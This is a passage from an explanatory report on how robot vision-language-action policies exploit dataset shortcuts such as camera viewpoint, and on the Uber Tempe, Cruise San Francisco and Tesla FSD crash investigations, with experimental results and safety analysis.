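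When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on the Object tasks and fell substantially only on the Long tasks. Rewording the instructions had lowered the ten policies' success rates by only 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop, but this may not mean that they understood the instructions well.

In the last test, the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object already in the scene, such as "pick up the tomato sauce" instead of "pick up the alphabet soup". The success rate fell nearly to zero. In most of the recordings they examined, the arm carried out the original task, and in one it picked up the soup when the instruction named the butter. The policies had coped with reworded instructions largely because they were ignoring the instructions.

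This is the same kind of shortcut as in Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons example. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, a policy can predict the right movements from the scene alone and is not penalised for ignoring the words.

### How the viewpoint gives away the task

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that pooling data from many laboratories can create new coincidences of this kind, even though it should break them. They examined 27 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment and found that most contained fewer than ten distinct tasks. Of the about 182,000 distinct tasks in total, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset. The images within each dataset were also very similar. Even DROID, a recent dataset designed to be more varied, was orders of magnitude less varied than ordinary collections of photographs.

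The researchers call this fragmentation. If one laboratory always films from the left while its robot picks up cans, and another always films from the right while its robot folds towels, the viewpoint alone predicts the task. In simulation, the researchers told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke instead, a task found only in a different dataset.

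Xing and colleagues use information theory to measure how strong such a coincidence is. Let u stand for what should determine the movement, such as the instruction and the position of the target, and v for what should not, such as the viewpoint. The entropy H measures variety in bits. A factor that never changes has an entropy of 0, one with two equally likely values has 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that knowing one factor gives about the other. The researchers scale it so that 0 means no connection and 1 means that each factor completely determines the other:

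normalised mutual information = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Now take two datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and assume that within each one every task is equally likely to appear from every viewpoint. The viewpoint then tells you which dataset a recording came from and nothing else, so I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit. Let C be the sum of four entropies, those of u and v in each dataset. Pooling the datasets averages the two entropies of each factor and adds 1 bit for the choice of dataset, so H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2. The formula becomes

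normalised mutual information = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each laboratory recorded one task from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly. If each laboratory recorded four equally common tasks from four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result is 4/12, or 0.33.

In that second case the viewpoint still provides 1 bit of information about the task, because it narrows eight possible tasks to four. More variety within each laboratory therefore weakens the shortcut, but removing it requires the datasets to overlap.

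Xing and colleagues give a second formula for datasets that overlap, in which the connection between task and viewpoint disappears once both laboratories use all the same tasks and viewpoints. That is too optimistic, because it holds only if the shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both. Suppose two laboratories share two tasks and two viewpoints. One uses the first task and the first viewpoint each 90% of the time, and the other uses each 10% of the time. Someone who sees the first viewpoint and guesses the first task will still be right 82% of the time.

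The researchers also suggest that policies tend to follow the images instead of the words because the images differ much more between laboratories. The instructions are fairly similar, since most involve picking things up, putting them down, or opening and closing them. Networks tend to learn the larger and simpler differences first.

### Testing the explanation

Xing and colleagues tested their account in LIBERO by building two datasets in which the camera viewpoint was deliberately correlated with the starting position of a bowl. The task was to put the bowl on a red plate. Each dataset paired its own set of starting positions with its own range of viewpoints. They trained each policy on both datasets, then tested it on the pairings missing from the training data. People watched recordings of the attempts and scored each one 1 if the arm clearly did the task paired with that viewpoint in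 training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the instructed task.

When each dataset covered a narrow range of viewpoints and the two ranges were far apart, the policies relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance in all three policies tested. One of these, a π0 model, had relied on the viewpoint despite earlier training on large robot datasets. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they could do the task.

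More varied training data made one policy worse. Its success on unseen pairings of viewpoint and task fell to zero when the number of viewpoints increased from 2 to 10, because each task had its own viewpoint and the viewpoint alone identified the task. A laboratory could easily make this mistake by moving its camera every time it starts recording a new task.

A real arm behaved the same way. The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed from a left-hand camera, and 20 of it putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 on these recordings, then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials for each condition. The arm often reached for the bag that had been paired with that camera in training instead of the one named in the instruction. Its average shortcut score was 0.6,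 and it succeeded 20% of the time.

Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, cut the shortcut score to 0 and raised the success rate to 75%. Showing one task from both sides was apparently enough to make the camera's position a poor predictor of the task, even though the added recordings never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left.

Data augmentation can provide some of the same benefit without new demonstrations. Xing and colleagues used an image-generating model to redraw each recording as if the other camera had filmed it. The shortcut score fell to 0.15 and success rose to 55%, a smaller gain than adding the third object produced. In another experiment, they cut objects out of the images, filled in the gaps and pasted in different objects. This also reduced reliance on the shortcut, in simulation and on the real arm. They have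 not tried either method on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, where the computing required and flaws in the generated images could be serious problems.

A similar coincidence can tie a movement to an object. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres. π0.5, the successor to π0, did both almost perfectly but failed when asked to rotate the banana. The researchers had more success with a design that handles the object's location and the type of movement separately, and that hides part of its visual input in half of the training examples.

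Fragmentation does not explain every failure in LIBERO-Plus. Xing and colleagues created their coincidences on purpose and say they have not identified which ones policies trained on Open X-Embodiment use. Moving the camera also causes a more basic problem. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* that the policy sees the scene from the camera's position but must give commands relative to the robot's base. If the camera never moves in training, the policy can memorise one conversion between the two. If it still used that conversion after the camera had turned 15 degrees around the base, a 20-centimetre reach would end about 5 centimetres to one side, enough to miss a correctly chosen cup. In another simulator, RLBench, a π0 model trained from one viewpoint succeeded 65.3% of the time, but only 6.3% after a rotation of this size.

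### Scores in late 2026

Newer policies cope with the changes much better. *ΔWAM*, published in October 2026, reports a LIBERO-Plus score of 87.8% for its own policy and 85.7% for π0.5. It is unclear whether the new policy is ahead, because its scores for the seven kinds of change average about 83% when weighted by the number of tests of each kind. The same calculation for π0.5 gives almost exactly its published total.

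Camera changes are still a problem for most policies. Wang and colleagues' six policies averaged 58.3% when the camera changed and 60.4% when the arm started in a different pose, compared with 95.4% under new lighting. In *ΔWAM*, π0.5's two lowest scores are 75.4% for camera changes and 77.5% for new starting poses. The new policy scores much higher with new starting poses (96.2%), but only 60.9% with new camera positions and 58.4%, its lowest score, with changes in layout. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar test for two-armed robots, it scored only 19.1% under camera changes, and the best policy in the comparison scored 45.6%.

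ΔWAM's training method partly explains these results. The policy learns to predict future video as well as movements, but most of each video is background that the arm doesn't affect. The developers therefore use a separate model to predict what would happen after eight slightly different versions of each demonstrated movement. The parts of the prediction that vary are the ones the arm can affect, and training gives more weight to errors there. Without this weighting, the policy scored 79.0%. The developers suggest that a large change of viewpoint takes the policy too far from the examples the weighting covers.

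The ordinary LIBERO score is not a reliable guide to how well a policy handles these changes. Of Wang and colleagues' six policies, π0.5 had the lowest score on LIBERO but the highest average over the six changes that did not involve language, at 85.3%. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest score on LIBERO and averaged 73.9%. Six policies whose LIBERO scores differ by less than two points are not enough to show that a high score is a bad sign. But a developer who picked the best of them on LIBERO would get Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which failed in more than half of the tests with a moved camera.

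Wang and colleagues also criticise the benchmark itself. They say its repeated layouts and small range of instructions reward "visual priors and task shortcuts", so a policy can do well by learning where things usually are. LIBERO-Plus shares part of this weakness because it uses the same 40 tasks. When only the lighting or tablecloth changes, the soup stays where it was, and a policy that reaches for the soup's usual position will pass. The test that swapped the target object would detect this, but it is not one of the seven kinds of change in the LIBERO-Plus score.

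High scores in simulation may also be a poor guide to performance under real lighting. π0.5 scored 96.9% on the LIBERO-Plus lighting tests. *ΔWAM* tested it on moving ingredients with a real robot hand, and its average progress score fell from 0.73 under normal light to 0.10 under green light. The paper's own policy went from 0.63 to 0.60. There were only three trials in each condition, so the exact scores are unreliable, but a drop as large as π0.5's is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect score in simulation.

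### Making policies less sensitive to the camera

The most direct remedy is to train on more varied scenes. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in altered simulations and kept the runs that still succeeded, more than 20,000 in all. Fine-tuning a version of OpenVLA-OFT on these runs raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training cameras were only 5 degrees from the test cameras, so the policy had seen very similar views.

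Its score with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new examples did not vary the starting pose. Replaying could not easily have varied it, because the same relative movements end in the wrong place if the arm starts somewhere else. The demonstrations don't show how to recover, as with a car that has drifted out of its lane.

Xing and colleagues note that the developers of two newer policies, π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics, largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and built their own datasets. In these, they held some factors fixed, such as the tasks or the type of robot, and varied others systematically.

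Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, went a step further and trained π0.5 on matched pairs of views. They reset the simulator to a moment in a demonstration and generated two images of it, one from the usual camera and one from a moved camera. The right movement is the same for both. Like π0, the policy turns random numbers into commands step by step, so the researchers could compare the adjustments it made for each image and penalise any difference:

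training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (adjustment from moved view − adjustment from usual view)²

The researchers hid the wrist camera throughout, so their scores are not comparable with the others from LIBERO-Plus. A policy trained from one fixed camera succeeded 16.8% of the time when the camera changed. Training on the paired images without the penalty raised this to 79.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 87.2%, so most of the improvement came from the extra views. When they applied the penalty to pairs of images that showed different moments, success fell to 25.8%.

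The penalty still helped at camera distances and horizontal angles left out of training, but at a new height the policy did worse than one trained without the penalty.

Huang and colleagues used three cameras at once to film demonstrations on a real robot. They then tested the policies from three new camera positions, with ten attempts per task at each position.

| Task, from new camera positions | Paired views only | With the penalty |
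|---|---|---|
| Put a battery in a box | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Close a laptop | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Take headphones off a stand | 5 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Total | 48 of 90 | 67 of 90 |

The two policies succeeded almost equally often from the original camera positions, 80 and 79 times out of 90, so a test that left the cameras in place would not have shown the difference. Many of the remaining failures with the headphones occurred because the new view hid the thin headband at the moment of grasping, and no training method can recover information that is missing from the image.

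The method needs several synchronised cameras while people record the demonstrations, which rules out most existing robot datasets. Other methods require the exact position of the camera when the robot is working, and that information becomes wrong as soon as someone knocks the camera. Li and colleagues designed CamVLA to do without it. From a single image, CamVLA predicts the movement as seen from the camera and, separately, the camera's orientation relative to the robot's base. A fixed formula then combines them:

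movement relative to base = R × movement relative to camera

where R is the rotation that corresponds to the predicted orientation.

Li and colleagues tested this design on a real arm with five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. They trained every policy on demonstrations from five viewpoints, then turned each of three test cameras around the robot's base by up to 15 degrees. Each figure in the table comes from 300 attempts, for a total of 4,800.

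| Camera turned by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

At 15 degrees, CamVLA raised π0's successes from 48 to 88 out of 300. But π0 was already 16 percentage points better with CamVLA when the cameras had not moved, and both versions lost about 50 points between 0 and 15 degrees. CamVLA seems to have improved the policies in general more than it made them robust to camera movement. Training on five viewpoints was also not enough to prepare either standard policy for a modest rotation.

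It may be easier to adapt a policy after the camera has moved. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave π0.5 one new demonstration of each simulated LIBERO task under the changed conditions. They left the network unchanged but multiplied each feature from its vision component by one learned number and added another. This took only about 4,000 adjustable values and raised the success rate at new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million values inside the vision component raised it to 90.8%, about the same as with a standard fine-tuning method that adjusts 467 million.

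Such a small correction could hardly have retaught the policy 40 tasks, so the knowledge of how to move was evidently still there. The new viewpoint had mainly distorted the visual information reaching the rest of the network. The drawback is that somebody has to record a new demonstration of every task each time the camera moves. They also have to know that it has moved, which the alarms described in a later section can help detect.

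## Two crashes in which the car detected a person and misjudged what it saw

Most of the failures described so far began inside a network that had learned the wrong thing from its training examples. In two of the best-documented self-driving car crashes, the sensors detected a person well before impact. Much of the harm came from the software that turned those detections into tracks, predictions and braking commands, and from decisions people at the two companies had made.

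### How the Tempe car lost a woman's path

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by street lights, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

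The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their data and labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or, if unknown, "other". It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels the software then gave her. The first label came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

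| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
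| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It could not work out speed or direction from a single position, so after most of the changes it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted slightly longer, the software had some history to use, but it assumed she was travelling along the lane. Neither prediction had her walking into the car's path. Piazzoni and colleagues' simulated car failed to brake for a similar reason, because it treated a pedestrian as a new object after each lost detection. The car in Tempe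 never lost the woman, but it discarded her history when her label changed.

The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crossings.

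The NTSB does not explain why the labels kept changing. Training is a plausible cause, because someone walking beside a bicycle has features of two of the software's categories, and the training data may have contained few examples of people doing this at night. The rules about goals and history, however, were design decisions in the software around the network. If the software had kept the woman's earlier positions and given them more weight than the label, it could have detected that something was moving steadily across the road without identifying the object.

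### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one requiring unusually hard or sudden braking. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The delay was meant to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator time to take over.

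Uber added this delay because of false alarms. A car that checks for hazards ten times a second and wrongly detects an emergency once in 100,000 checks would brake hard for no reason about every three hours, risking a rear-end collision each time. Waiting to see whether a hazard persists filters out the briefest false alarms. But the Tempe car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began, a speed at which it would cover about 19 metres in a second.

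The car's braking rules made matters worse. It would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would just sound an alert and slow down gradually. It therefore did not brake hard when a crash was certain, even though a lower speed might have saved a life.

Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, although police tests found that the SUV could average about 9 on that road. It also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, reaching the braking limit from no braking took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

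The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only a fifth of a second before Uber's software had recognised the emergency. The car avoided the woman in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

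Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion in track tests with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### The operator as a fallback

Uber relied mainly on the operator to act in an emergency, but the software did not warn her when it began suppressing the brakes, and an alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to avoid her.

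The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. People are bad at watching for failures in an automated system, and they get worse as the system fails less often. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's conduct and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

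Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with many changes. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict a pedestrian crossing at any point along the road. Uber removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as quickly and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It also moved its own radars to a different frequency, which let Volvo's emergency braking stay on. Each car again had a second operator, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

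Uber tested its software changes by simulating the crash with the September 2018 version. The software correctly labelled the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. This shows that the changes addressed the known fault, but simulating one crash that the engineers had already studied gives little evidence of how the software would handle others.

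Uber also reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Braking from that speed takes less than a third of the distance it takes from 45 mph, so the software could wait until objects were much closer before reacting. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at the speeds Uber had used in Tempe.

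### How the San Francisco robotaxi lost track of a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

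The robotaxi's lidar detected the woman 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and the software correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. She stepped onto a crossing against the signal and walked through the robotaxi's lane while it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. A learned prediction model correctly forecast that she would clear the lane in time. She then stopped in the next lane because of oncoming traffic. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

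Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that the robotaxi should have slowed down while the pedestrian was on the crossing, as California's traffic rules seem to require. This would have given it more time to react. Koopman is criticising the driving policy, since the prediction was right.

The robotaxi also had information it could have used to predict the first crash. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the planning software considered only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's own path, not whether they might hit each other and the impact might change where they went. Koopman (2024) reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise employees called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but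 considers it quite foreseeable that people will be struck and thrown into another lane.

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the robotaxi was tracking her only intermittently. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed face down in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It still detected an object in its path and was programmed to treat unidentified objects as possible pedestrians, so it issued commands to steer away and brake. It did so only 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph in that time.

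Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely only if the command to brake had come at the moment she landed. The command came about half a second later. Human drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a person who began reacting when she landed would have hit her too. Exponent also says that the robotaxi might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation, because that collision happened about two seconds before the last moment at which braking would have worked.

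Koopman relates the half-second delay to the trade-off Uber faced between reacting quickly to real obstacles and braking for imaginary ones. The published parts of Exponent's report do not show whether Cruise chose the delay for that reason, but Cruise did have trouble with needless braking. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 units running older software. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, these units could brake unexpectedly and cause a vehicle following closely to run into them.

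### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

The robotaxi was programmed either to stay where it was after a collision or to pull over out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of it had made contact and how severe the impact seemed. A frontal impact with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. The software treated a side impact as less severe and responded by pulling the car over to the outermost lane.

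The software located the point of contact using the woman's tracked position from just before the impact. By then she was so close to the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and recorded a side impact.

An error in the robotaxi's map also contributed. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, which was far enough over for a pullover, but the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software calculated that the car still had to move. After stopping for a twentieth of a second, the car set off again with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph. If either the map or the recorded point of impact had been correct, the car would probably have stayed still.

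Exponent concluded that the unstable labels did not contribute to this second movement, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles as a possible pedestrian. The wrong position led to the movement, so a fix like Uber's, which stopped a change of label from erasing an object's history, would not by itself have prevented the dragging.

Training may have contributed in another way. The left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman infers that the training data contained no images of legs sticking out from under the car. This is plausible because recordings of ordinary driving would hardly ever include such a scene. But better recognition would have helped only if the software had used it to cancel the pullover.

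Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The system worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation. The same was true of the braking rules in Tempe.

### What Cruise disclosed and fixed

Cruise had no safety driver in the car. Its remote staff in Arizona could advise a robotaxi that sent a request for help, but they did not continuously supervise its driving. The car sent a request after the collision but began moving again before receiving a reply.

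The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. In those meetings, employees played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, but it called the company's approach "fundamentally flawed" and blamed poor leadership, among other things.

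Because of this silence, officials did not know about the second movement and could not question the software that had caused it. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff.

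In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless cars. Cruise said the car would have stayed still after the October crash if it had had the update. The recall describes no changes to the tracking, the map or how quickly the car braked, so it addressed the dragging but not the first impact.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise based this on past driving data and simulations. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between about 5% and 40%, so the crash is consistent with it. Even the lower rate matters for a large fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they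 would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

There is little independent evidence that the update worked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) says that five of these involved collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall, the end of Cruise's operations and the absence of its software from public roads. Cruise had installed the update in cars with safety drivers, but its cars never drove enough miles without them to test a fix for such a rare event.

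### Choosing a fallback after perception has failed

Pulling over was meant to bring the car to what companies call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. In San Francisco, the software based its decision to pull over on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, so the tracking error led directly to the wrong response.

This problem is more likely after a collision than a system's ordinary test results would suggest, because perception errors help cause collisions. Suppose the software has the wrong position for a pedestrian in 1% of encounters, and that those encounters are 50 times as likely to end in a collision as the others. The position would then be wrong in about a third of collisions:

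0.01 × 50 ÷ (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.34

A team that checked the fallback using ordinary encounters would greatly overestimate how often it would be appropriate.

A fallback is safer if the car chooses it using information that does not depend on the part that may have failed. In San Francisco, the dragging ended because the woman's body resisted the car's movement and made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car and stopped it, still without recognising that anyone was underneath. Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel's report, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. In Tempe, Volvo's braking system could have provided a similar independent check, but Uber had switched it off. A later section covers other fallbacks that do not need vision.

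The software could also have used the data it already had. It had been tracking a pedestrian a few metres away, lost track of her when another car hit her, and then detected a collision of its own. Koopman argues that this should have been enough to keep the car still until someone at the remote centre had checked the scene.

Staying put can also cause problems. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times that robotaxis were blocking roads and disrupting their work, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. In this case, though, waiting would have done little harm, because remote staff were connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the impact. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet.

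## Camera-only driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone, whereas the cars in Tempe and San Francisco also carried lidar. FSD can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US regulator NHTSA is investigating nine crashes of cars using FSD in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The agency wants to know whether the software detected the loss of visibility and warned the driver in time.

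### What the conditions do to an image

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light from a vehicle ahead never reaches the camera, and scattered daylight takes its place, so the vehicle and the road behind it fade towards the same grey. A standard formula describes the loss:

contrast at the camera = contrast in clear air × e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance in metres and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. Visibility means the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains, so a visibility of 100 metres gives a β of about 0.03. A vehicle 50 metres away then keeps about 22% of its contrast, and one 150 metres away keeps about 1%. Airborne dust has a similar effect, but a dust cloud can have a sharp edge, so a car may go from a clear view to almost none within a second.

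Glare removes information in two ways. Each pixel can register only so much light, and anything brighter gives the same maximum reading. If a white lorry and the sky behind it both exceed that limit, they look identical in the image. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, which adds stray light to the rest of the image. This makes faint differences harder to detect, because the number of photons (particles of light) a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root. If a pixel showing a car collects 100 photons and one showing the road beside it collects 60, the random variation is about 10, so the difference of 40 stands out. If stray light adds 1,000 photons to each, the difference is still 40 but the variation is about 33. Averaging over many pixels can still reveal a large object nearby, but a distant one covers too few pixels for this to work.

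In April 2025 Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. That could preserve faint differences that ordinary processing discards, but it could not restore detail that a saturated pixel never recorded, or light that fog scattered before it reached the camera.

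### Why the output can still be confident

A network can report that the road is clear, with high confidence, from an image that contains no information about the road. Probability theory shows why:

p(vehicle | image) = p(vehicle) × p(image | vehicle) ÷ p(image)

If the fog is so thick that the camera would record the same grey image with or without a vehicle ahead, the last two terms cancel. That leaves p(vehicle), which is how often there is a vehicle in that position. If that is 1 time in 1,000, a perfectly trained network will give a 99.9% chance that the road is clear. It might give the same figure on a sunny day when the road is plainly empty, in which case software that receives only the figure cannot distinguish the two situations.

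Real networks may do worse than this, because people who label training images can draw boxes only around the vehicles they can see. Some washed-out images may therefore be labelled "empty" when a vehicle was there.

A degradation detector is a runtime monitor that estimates whether the cameras could show a vehicle if one were there, and alerts the driver if they could not. The next section covers general methods for building such alarms.

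The alert also has to come early. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 59 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in roughly three seconds at its original speed. At 30 metres per second, the stopping distance is about 109 metres. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car on a motorway may already be too close to stop when a stationary vehicle appears in the image, so the detector has to respond to the fog itself.

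A driver can usually see fog without an alert, but cannot tell how much of the road the cameras still capture. If the car doesn't slow down, the driver may assume the cameras have a good view.

### What NHTSA has found so far

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of reduced visibility. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis (EA26002). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and lists nine crashes, including the fatal one and one that injured somebody.

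Tesla introduced its degradation detector when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the detector again missed the conditions or gave too little warning. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

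Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash under federal crash-reporting rules on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not say the update would have prevented those three, and its analysis suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original detector and the updated version.

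The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

*Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, explains that upgrading an investigation means NHTSA has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. None of this is a finding that the cars are defective. The next step could be a recall, or NHTSA could close the case.

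### Questions about the detector and the driver

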